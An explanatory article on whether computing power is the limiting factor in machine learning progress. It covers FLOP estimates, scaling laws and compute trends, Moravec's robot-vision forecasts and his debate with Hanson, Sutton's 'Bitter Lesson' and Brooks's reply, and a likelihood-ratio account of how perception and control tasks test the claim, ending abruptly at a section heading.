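# Perception and control tasks as tests of whether computation limits machine learning progress

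## What does it mean to say that computation is the limiting factor?

In machine learning, a program acquires an ability from examples or practice rather than from rules written by a programmer. Progress depends on computing power, data and methods, and forecasters disagree about which of these is the limiting factor. Some expect machines to improve roughly as fast as computing power grows. Others think the limit is a shortage of data or good ideas. Since the 1990s, people have looked for evidence in perception tasks, such as recognising speech, and control tasks, such as driving a car.

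The computation claim is that computing power limits progress more than data or methods do. It has at least four versions, and people can easily defend one with evidence for another.

### Counting computation

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means running examples through the model, measuring how wrong the output is, and adjusting each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Researchers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP is a total, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. Older papers often use the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10^15 operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

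OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", shows how to estimate the total for a model whose design is public. One of its examples is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular in 2012. Passing one image through AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, and each step is two operations. Training takes about three times the work of that forward pass, because the computer must also go backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. The training set held 1.2 million images and the network went through it 90 times:

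0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI checked the figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the days of training and an assumed utilisation of 33 percent. The result agreed with the original figure to within about 10 percent.

In a typical language model, each parameter is used in about one multiply-and-add per token (a word or piece of a word). The same factors of two and three then give the approximation training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, which still appears in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By this estimate, its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, more than a million times AlexNet's total.

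Running a trained model also takes computation. A single use takes little compared with training, but the total across all uses can be large. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computation in the field, estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computation in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users. In control tasks, run-time computation also has a deadline. A self-driving car must steer immediately, so it is limited by the FLOP/s available to it at that moment.

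Methods are a model's design and training procedure. Better methods let a developer reach the same result with less computation or data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* depicts it as a leftward shift in the curve of capability against computation. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a fixed scoring method.

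A perceptual task means turning raw input, such as sound or pixels, into a correct description. In a control task, the system chooses actions moment by moment, and each action changes what happens next. People must collect and label photographs before a network can learn from them, but a program that learns a computer game produces its own data by playing, so more computation directly gives it more data. A robot arm also produces data by acting, but only as fast as physical movement allows.

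### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how error falls as some resource grows. For computation, the usual form is:

error = irreducible error + (constant ÷ computation)^exponent

Irreducible error would remain even with unlimited resources, because the data are noisy or ambiguous. For example, a mumbled word may fit two transcripts equally well. The rest of the error is reducible. Suppose the reducible error is 10 percent and the exponent is 0.1. Ten times the computation multiplies the reducible error by 10^−0.1, or about 0.794, which leaves about 7.9 percent. A hundred times the computation leaves about 6.3 percent. Halving the reducible error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the computation.

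An exponent of 0.1 is realistic. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, a type of neural network, of many sizes to predict images, video and other data piece by piece. The first column of numbers below gives some of their exponents, along with language results they took from earlier work. The other two columns are calculated from these exponents.

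| What the network predicts | Exponent for computation | Reducible loss left after 10× computation | Computation needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 65% | about 38× |
| Video | 0.14 | 72% | about 140× |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 79% | about 1,000× |
| Language | 0.048 | 90% | about 1.9 million× |

The language row is not strictly comparable with the others, because its formula has no irreducible part and so describes the whole loss. Loss measures how much probability the model assigned to what actually came next, not the percentage of mistakes, and it is only loosely related to success on a task. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to classify photographs, classification kept improving with model size even where the predictive loss had almost reached its minimum.

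Data also has scaling laws. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) divided training sets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition into subsets that doubled in size, and looked for the best model at each size. Error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four fields, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas theory had led them to expect 0.5 or 1. Better model designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. If the same holds for computation, a better method reduces error as much as multiplying computation by a fixed factor. With an exponent of 0.1, that factor is 2.9 for a method that removes a tenth of the reducible error.

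*Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) defines a scaling law as describing the effect of one limiting resource while the others stay fixed. A smooth curve for computation therefore shows the effect of computation when no other resource is in short supply.

### Four versions of the claim

The historical version of the claim is that past progress tracked computation. Its best-known statement is Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, the essay argues that researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, gained for a while, and were then overtaken by general methods that could use more computation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than four hundred AI researchers, and Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race* reports that 59 percent of them named computation as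 the main driver of the previous decade's progress. But data, budgets and methods all grew in the same years, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the progress came from computation. OpenAI's 2018 analysis lists important results that needed little computation, including the paper that introduced the transformer, which used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than a leading image network had used.

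The sufficiency version is the stronger claim that known methods would master a task if given more computation. An example is Gwern Branwen's "strong scaling hypothesis", which is that once there is a design that works at any size, training ever larger copies of it will produce ever more sophisticated behaviour. This version can be false even if the historical version is true, because error may fall with computation for ten years and then level off while still too high for the task.

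In the marginal sense used in economics, computation is the limiting factor when one more unit of it produces more progress than one more unit of data or research. The units need a common measure, usually money, and the answer can change from year to year. The researchers in the CSET survey seem to have expected such a change, since only 40 percent thought computation would be the main driver of progress over the next decade, and more of them chose algorithms. *Resource Democratization*, which reports on more than 500 AI researchers, found more concern about talent and data than about access to computation. Both results are opinions, and CSET warned that researchers may overrate how much researchers contribute to progress.

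The threshold version is that machines will match brains once they have a brain's computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued for this from the growth of hardware, and Ajeya Cotra's later "biological anchors" report used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation training would take. A brain's computing power is a rate, measured in FLOP/s, whereas training computation is a total. A machine could therefore reach a brain's rate and still lack the training that evolution and childhood gave animals.

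### The same formula, with data held fixed

Language models supply a well-measured formula in which data has its own term, so they make a convenient example. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one equation to the results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered much of the data from a published graph, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and obtained this corrected version, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

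loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

The first number is the irreducible loss. For a starting point of 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the same as an earlier language model called Gopher, the formula gives the following.

| Case | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5 × 10^23 | 0.182 |
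| Same computation, 4× data | 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 0.161 |
| 10× computation, same data | 2.8 trillion | 300 billion | 5 × 10^24 | 0.155 |
| 10× computation, data to match | 221 billion | 3.8 trillion | 5 × 10^24 | 0.107 |
| Unlimited computation, same data | unlimited | 300 billion | unlimited | 0.132 |

If a developer has plenty of text and increases model size and data together, ten times the computation lowers the reducible loss from 0.161 to 0.107, and the historical version would look right. If the text runs out at 300 billion tokens, ten times the computation lowers the loss to 0.155, while four times the data would have lowered it to 0.161 with no extra computation. The marginal version is then false unless data is very expensive. If the task needs a loss of 0.12, the sufficiency version is also false, because even an infinitely large model trained on that text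 would only reach 0.132.

Part of this has happened. Chinchilla was trained to test the prediction in the second row, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks with a quarter of the parameters, over four times the data and about the same computation.

The other rows are less reliable. The fitted models had at most about 16 billion parameters, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that this kind of formula becomes less accurate the further it extrapolates beyond the computation used in the runs it was fitted to. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that models with very few tokens per parameter had higher losses than the formula predicted. The 2.8-trillion-parameter model has very few tokens per parameter, so 0.155 probably makes computation look more useful than it is. However, the formula assumes that the model sees each token once, so the table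 leaves out another way to use computation, which is to train on the same data many times, as AlexNet did.

### Training runs and experiments

Before a laboratory commits to a large training run, it does many smaller ones to find out which methods work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' research computation budgets went to the final training runs of released models. The shares were 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, also Chinese. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and because experiments use chips less efficiently, the final runs' share of the FLOP is probably higher.

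The computation used for final training runs can fall while the computation used for experiments rises. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the final run of OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely took less computation than GPT-4.5's, while the total for developing it probably rose. New techniques for the last stage of training had reduced the computation needed in the main stage roughly tenfold for the same performance. Judged by final runs alone, better methods mattered more than additional computation. But OpenAI needed experiments to make those methods work, and its estimated spending on research computation rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

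So methods are partly a product of computation, and whether computation is the limiting factor depends heavily on how large that part is. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats computation for experiments as the only input to better methods in its main model. In that model, halving the growth of computation halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. When researchers' labour is added as an input, the drop is about 45 percent. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether more research labour could make up for missing computation. Labour replaces computation easily in its baseline model, but hardly at all in a second model that allows for experiments having to grow along with the largest AI models.

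Defenders of the computation claim can answer almost any counterexample by arguing that, if a clever method solved the task, computation must have been needed to find the method. That may be true, but it makes the claim very hard to test. A fair test has to specify whether the extra computation goes into training a known method or searching for a new one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) divides computation further, modelling training, experiments and run-time use as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside data and labour.

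### How fast training computation has grown

According to OpenAI's 2018 analysis, the computation used to produce notable results doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, in line with improvements in chips. From 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months, and between AlexNet and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero it rose 300,000-fold. Most of that increase happened because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

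Later estimates of the growth in compute were lower. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 note by Alex Lyzhov, found that the compute used in the largest runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, studied 123 milestone systems and estimated that compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. For a separate group of very large models, which began in late 2015, they estimated a doubling time of about 10 months. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, calculated that if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest model would cost more than the annual GDP of the United States by 2026. They concluded that the trend had to break within two or three years.

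The trend did break, though growth remained very fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, reports that training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and rising about 10,000-fold in all. More chips, better chips and longer runs all contributed. The largest training run for which Epoch AI had a figure was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a billion times AlexNet's total. Under Lohn and Musser's projection of the 3.4-month trend, the largest model would have passed that level in 2022, but Grok 4 came out in 2025.

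*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an outside estimate, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and those of 2028 at 2 × 10^28 FLOP. By its estimate, the 2026 models have enough data, but the 2028 models will need 4.5 times as much as they have.

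## Why were perception and control used to test the claim?

The best-known early case for the computation claim came from robotics. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University had worked on robot vision since the early 1970s, and for most of that time his computers hardly got faster. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argued that AI programs tend to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. He drew most of his evidence, and his estimate of the brain's computing power, from perception and control.

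He measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. This is a rate, like FLOP/s, but an instruction can be any basic step a processor takes, such as fetching a number from memory.

### What programs could do at each speed

From thirty years of robot vision, Moravec drew up a rough scale.

| Computer speed | What a vision program could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background | Early robot vision |
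| 10 MIPS | Follow a complex grey patch | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road | Long trips by Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicles |
| 1,000 MIPS | Get a coarse sense of three-dimensional space | Several stereo-vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

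The bottom row is an extrapolation. A program that needs an hour at 10 MIPS would need 3.6 seconds at 10,000 MIPS if computing speed were the only limit. The row for roads is also approximate. Moravec reported in *Rise of the Robots*, a December 1999 magazine article, that the Navlab vehicle that crossed the United States in 1995 ran on a 25-MIPS laptop and drove itself more than 95 percent of the time. The scale is probably accurate to within a factor of several.

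Moravec thought that reading and speech recognition had followed the same path. At the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, programs appeared that could read most printed text using hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Handwriting recognition developed similarly. In 1992, a Carnegie Mellon group demonstrated Sphinx II, a speech recognition program that could handle any English speaker and a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuitry.

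But Sphinx II had also learned from hundreds of hours of recordings made by thousands of volunteers, so faster hardware, more data and a statistical method arrived together. In Moravec's explanation, learning became useful because computers got faster. At 1 MIPS, he wrote, carefully hand-written programs gave the best results, whereas 100-MIPS programs had so many adjustable settings that a learning procedure could choose them better than a programmer could. He may be right about the method, but his explanation doesn't account for the recordings.

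His better historical evidence was a long pause in the growth of computing power available to AI programs. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because laboratories bought cheaper machines rather than faster ones, and robots improved little. From 1990 the power available to a program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and robots began to drive across countries and find their way along office corridors. Chess was the visible exception because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs improved steadily from the 1950s until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

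Chess, the field that had fast computers, progressed while the others did not, which is more convincing than a simple correlation. But chess is only one exception, and it differs from vision in other ways. A chess program contains the exact rules, so it can compute the result of a move without any data about the world.

### From the retina to the brain

To estimate how much power human-level performance would take, Moravec looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose work he could reproduce in software. He chose the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement and passes the results to the brain. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying signals from one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. The conversion is then:

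1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec checked this against Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the agreement is weak support.

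Scaling up from the retina to the brain is the most doubtful step. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) described how his estimate had changed. In the 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second. In the 1980s he started from the retina and scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. If computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold error in the estimate changes the predicted date for computers to match the brain by less than seven years.

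### Moravec's paradox

In the 1950s a computer could do the work of thousands of clerks. Yet *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, another of Moravec's essays, recalls that such machines, when fitted with a camera and an arm, took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks. Researchers now call this contrast Moravec's paradox. Many tasks that people find difficult, such as long calculations, are easy for machines, while tasks a small child does without effort, such as recognising and picking up a toy, are hard.

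In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Animals had to find food and escape predators, so hundreds of millions of years of selection made their brains extremely good at recognition and navigation. Arithmetic had no survival value, and people do it with neurons that evolved for something else. In 1998, he had estimated human ability at general calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, compared with 100 million MIPS for the brain as a whole.

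If that is right, a machine can beat people at arithmetic with almost no computing power, so its success there is poor evidence about what hardware makes possible. It would need something close to the brain's full power to compete with people at seeing and moving. Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared growing computer power to a flood that would cover the peaks last.

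He also said that if his assumption was wrong, people would someday find particular animal or human skills that robots still lacked even when their computers had enough power to match the whole brain. Perception and control could therefore test the assumption as well as illustrate it, although researchers in 1999 could not yet give robots that much computing power.

Another explanation of the paradox depends less on hardware. People can describe how they do algebra, so programmers could write down the steps, but nobody can describe how they recognise a face. Vision may have been hard because programmers didn't know what steps to write, in which case examples to learn from might have mattered as much as computer speed.

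### The exchange with Robin Hanson

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, made a similar point about Moravec's choice of fields. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition precisely because they thought computing power limited progress in those fields. They had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. If they were right about their own problems, faster computers would not bring the same progress there, so Moravec's examples could be a biased sample even if they were all correct.

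Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by copying conscious thought. Most intuitive intelligence was unconscious, he wrote, and needed trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Since this reply made knowledge a requirement again, Hanson asked whether Moravec accepted that acquiring it might not speed up with hardware. Moravec never answered directly. He said that bigger AI systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted, and hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for it.

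Hanson had also asked whose computer was supposed to determine the pace of progress. If it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up progress by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the fastest machine that any AI researcher could use, Moravec needed to show how fast that machine had been between 1960 and 1990. Some AI laboratories, for example, had owned Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors.

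During a sabbatical in 1992, Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Because the processors communicated slowly, he never got more than about 40 useful MIPS, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. He also calculated that pooling all the equipment in 1 percent of laboratories would put them about seven years ahead, but he thought the political reaction would cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson replied that even this would be an improvement by Moravec's reasoning, since the remaining tenth of the money would go to a hundredth of the researchers.

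Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in "extreme scenarios", such as a few researchers suddenly receiving 100 trillion operations per second, but he maintained that computer power was the pacing factor under the conditions of the time. A few days later he offered a model in which a researcher and a baseline workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, full AI needs 10^8 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. Closing the millionfold gap takes 20 doublings, so researchers with baseline workstations wait about 20 years. The table gives his four scenarios, each with a total computer cost of $100 million a year. The last column, which he did not include, gives the number of researchers multiplied by the number of years.

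| Researchers | Yearly computer spending for each | Hardware is sufficient in year | Researcher-years of work by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 | 140 |

Moving all the computers to ten people brings the date forward by only six years and removes more than 99 percent of the labour. Moravec doubted that ten researchers could do enough trial and error in that time. He wrote that many contributions depended on luck, and that luck depended on having enough lottery tickets. So in his model, computation sets the earliest possible date for AI, and AI arrives then only if researchers have already made the necessary discoveries. This claim is narrower than his paper's and easier to defend.

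Hanson called Moravec's argument the start of a model. He asked for what economists call a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Here it would give the rate of successful trials for a given number of researchers and amount of computing power. That formula and an estimate of how many trials AI required would be enough to work out the best research plan. Hanson said that if large numbers of workers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec did not supply a production function, but recent forecasting models that combine research labour with computation for experiments try to do so.

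Other commentators doubted that speed deserved so much attention. Włodzisław Duch, who worked on neural networks, recalled Japan's "fifth generation" project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make but had achieved little. He thought speed and the right structure were both necessary. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence, given that its brain was only a thousand times smaller than a person's, while AI's shortage of computing power had been a hundred millionfold.

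### What Moravec predicted, and what happened

Moravec made forecasts about both hardware and abilities, and readers have sometimes confused the two. In the 1980s he projected that a $10 million supercomputer would have the brain's computing power before 2010. This was a forecast about the hardware someone could buy and did not imply that human-level AI would exist by then. In 1998 he predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

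Moravec's forecasts about abilities are clearest in *Rise of the Robots*, where he described four generations of robots and gave dates for the first and last.

| Generation | Computing power | Expected abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like, by 2010 | 5,000 MIPS | Almost any simple chore, but only as programmed |
| Mouse-like | 100,000 MIPS | Improves on the job through rewards and penalties |
| Monkey-like | 5 million MIPS | Rehearses tasks in a simulation before doing them |
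| Human-like, by 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Abstracts and generalises |

The hardware forecasts were fairly accurate. Moravec noted that in 2004 Virginia Tech built a machine from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million that ran at over 10^13 operations per second, his 1980s estimate of the brain's speed. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 at $1,599, can do about 8 × 10^13 arithmetic operations per second, close to his later estimate of 10^14. A graphics card reaches such speeds only on work that splits into many similar steps, so it is not equivalent to 80 million MIPS for every program, but neural networks consist largely of such work.

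The lizard-like, general-purpose robot that Moravec had predicted did not arrive on time. It was supposed to be as big as a person and able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. *Robots are narrowing the gap with humans* (Boyd, 2009) listed robots that could peel a banana, steer a car through city traffic or play the violin, and others that companies had just demonstrated as gardeners and receptionists. There was mostly a different machine for each job. By 2010, many homes had small robot vacuum cleaners, which Moravec had expected to come first, but none had the general-purpose robot.

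Slow hardware can't explain the missed 2010 deadline. High-end desktop computers had reached about 1,000 MIPS by 1999. At the yearly doubling Moravec reported, they would have passed 5,000 MIPS around 2002, leaving about eight years to write the software. In the talk *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described "amazing amounts of compute" aboard robots. Three-dollar chips for controlling motors outperformed the main processors in robots from fifteen years earlier. Even so, the talk's subtitle was a warning that demonstration videos are not enough.

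This is evidence against the threshold version of the computation claim, if one trusts the conversion from MIPS to lizard-like ability. A defender could answer that the robots of 2010 had enough power to run a lizard-like program but nobody had used enough to train one. Moravec had expected training to happen in factories, perhaps on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the robot's own computer. The defence is reasonable, but it replaces a claim about speed with one about the total computation used in training, which Moravec did not estimate in his forecasts.

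### Sutton's bitter lesson

Two decades after Moravec's paper, Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), drew on almost the same fields. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he used chess, Go, speech and vision as examples of general methods overtaking those built on human knowledge. He attributed this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount of computation, which leaves building in their own knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a method. Over a slightly longer period, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform the others.

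Richard Sutton thought that search, which means trying out many possible moves or answers, and learning were the two methods that could use more and more computation without limit. Deep Blue won at chess by searching very deeply, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games they played against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did much more computation won a competition in the 1970s against programs containing knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, researchers had written programs to look for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed features. Neural networks replaced these programs and kept only a few assumptions, such as convolution, in which the same small filter scans every part of the picture.

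Sutton's argument is about how two kinds of method compare as computation gets cheaper, so it does not depend on Moravec's retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power. It also gives no dates, which makes it harder to refute. When a hand-built method is ahead, a supporter can always say that not enough time has passed.

Hanson's complaint about the choice of fields also applies to Sutton, since three of Sutton's four examples were on Moravec's list. The effects of computation and data also remain hard to separate, because Sutton credited the recent gains in speech recognition to more computation "together with learning on huge training sets" without distinguishing their contributions.

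### Brooks's reply

Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot and had long led robotics research at MIT, published his answer, *A Better Lesson*, six days later. He argued that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work. People still designed each network and its training procedure. Convolution itself built in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and a network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation.

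Sutton had listed convolution among the things modern networks keep, so he and Brooks agreed on the facts but disagreed about how much those things matter. Brooks's example shows a method that replaced a very large amount of computation and kept helping as systems grew. This counts against Sutton's view that built-in knowledge eventually holds a system back.

Brooks also objected that people put knowledge into the training data. His example was a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red and see the red in almost any light. A network could perhaps learn this from enough labelled photographs, but people would have to collect and label them, which Brooks regarded as another way of building in knowledge. He added that a person may need only a handful of examples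 where a network needs millions or billions.

His remaining objections were about hardware. Some chip designers thought the doubling time for computation on a single chip was increasing from one year to twenty. The computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Chips designed for one kind of network would save power, but engineers would have to design new ones when the problem changed.

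These points are arguments against relying on ever more computation, but they also support the idea that computation is scarce. A small robot that can't carry enough computing hardware is limited by computation. Slower chips did not stop large training runs from growing, partly because companies could buy more chips, but a battery-powered robot doesn't have that option.

### What they said later

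Brooks returned to the dispute in September 2025 with *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He conceded that learned systems for speech, images and language "undeniably worked much better" than what came before, and agreed that dropping hand-written models of speech sounds and edges had been critical to this. But he argued that engineers had still prepared the input. Speech systems, for example, usually receive sound that software has cut into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split into frequency bands, using techniques that grew out of telephone engineering. He argued that touch has no comparable tradition of recording and transmission.

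The argument is narrower than the one he made in 2019. He now accepts that systems should learn most of what they do, and insists that people choose carefully where that learning starts. The argument is more persuasive for sound than for language. In language, he counts the numerical representation of words as engineered, although he says the system learns those numbers from text.

Sutton's later statements are more surprising, because many people had read his essay as an argument for larger language models. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked him whether such models were an example of the bitter lesson. Sutton said that they used massive computation but also put in a great deal of human knowledge, and that they might run out of data. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He also called the lesson an empirical observation about seventy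 years of history that need not hold for the next seventy. When Patel remarked that AI systems could do difficult mathematics but lacked the continual learning found in all mammals, Sutton replied, "Moravec's paradox."

In July 2026 Sutton left the AI company Keen to start Oak Lab, which aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Brooks had cited the same figure for the human brain when arguing against Sutton. In an interview that month with 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, Sutton said that large language models waste energy and computation, and that the field's focus on human data over the previous eight years had disappointed him.

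Sutton also doesn't think that simulators can supply the missing experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a summary of a podcast with Sutton and his co-founder, reports their view that synthetic data is "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator. If so, robots must gather much of their experience at the speed of physical movement. In one project, a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, Sutton is trying to build robots sturdy enough to learn by trial and error for months.

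## What makes a task an easy or a hard test?

If Sutton is right that robots must gather experience at the speed of physical movement, a program's success at a computer game is weak evidence that more computation would also produce capable robots. How much success or failure should count therefore depends on the task.

A task is an easy test of the computation claim if more computation was likely to bring success on it even if the claim is false in general. It is a hard test if more computation was unlikely to bring success unless the claim is true. These terms don't describe how difficult the task is to do. StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players can't see most of what the opponent is doing, is an easy test even though people take years to master it, and folding laundry is a hard test even though a child can learn to fold a shirt in an afternoon. A task doesn't test the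 claim at all if the result would be the same whether or not the claim is true, as with multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers can do, or predicting a fair lottery, which no amount of computation can do.

### How much a result should count

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

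new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if the claim is false)

The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic, and nobody has measured them.

| Task (invented numbers) | Chance of success if the claim is true | Chance of success if it is false | Success multiplies the odds by | Failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
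| A computer game | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Robot manipulation | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.44 |

The failure column uses the chances of failing, so for the game it is 0.1 ÷ 0.4. Someone who starts at even odds would give the claim a 60 percent chance after a success at the game and 20 percent after a failure. For manipulation, the figures are 86 and 31 percent. Failure is therefore more informative than success on an easy test, and less informative on a hard one. The more informative result is also the less likely one, since this person would put the chance of success at 75 percent for the game and only 35 percent for manipulation.

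Manipulation changes the odds more in this example partly because its two probabilities are further apart. If they were 0.4 and 0.1, success would multiply the odds by 4 and failure would multiply them by 0.67, which is the exact mirror image of the game.

People can disagree most about the chance of success if the claim is false. If that chance is 0.3 for manipulation instead of 0.1, a success multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 2 rather than 6. People should estimate this chance before they see the result, because after a program succeeds it is easy to believe that it was always going to succeed.

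Multiplying the ratios for several results works only if the results are independent once we know whether the claim is true. If successes at five games were independent in this way, they would multiply the odds by 1.5^5, or about 7.6, which is more than one success at manipulation would. But computer games have a lot in common, and if the same features would have brought success at all five games or at none, the five successes together multiply the odds by only 1.5.

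The arithmetic also assumes that extra computation caused the success. If a laboratory succeeds with ten times the computation and ten times the data, someone who thinks data is the limit would have expected that success too, so the likelihood ratio is closer to 1.

A lack of success is also weaker evidence against the claim than a failed attempt, because the attempt may not have been made. Suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that anyone has yet tried a large amount of computation on manipulation, and that nothing else could have worked. With the table's numbers, the chance of seeing no success is then 94 percent if the claim is true and 99 percent if it is false, so seeing none lowers the odds that the claim is true by only about 5 percent.

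### Properties that place a task

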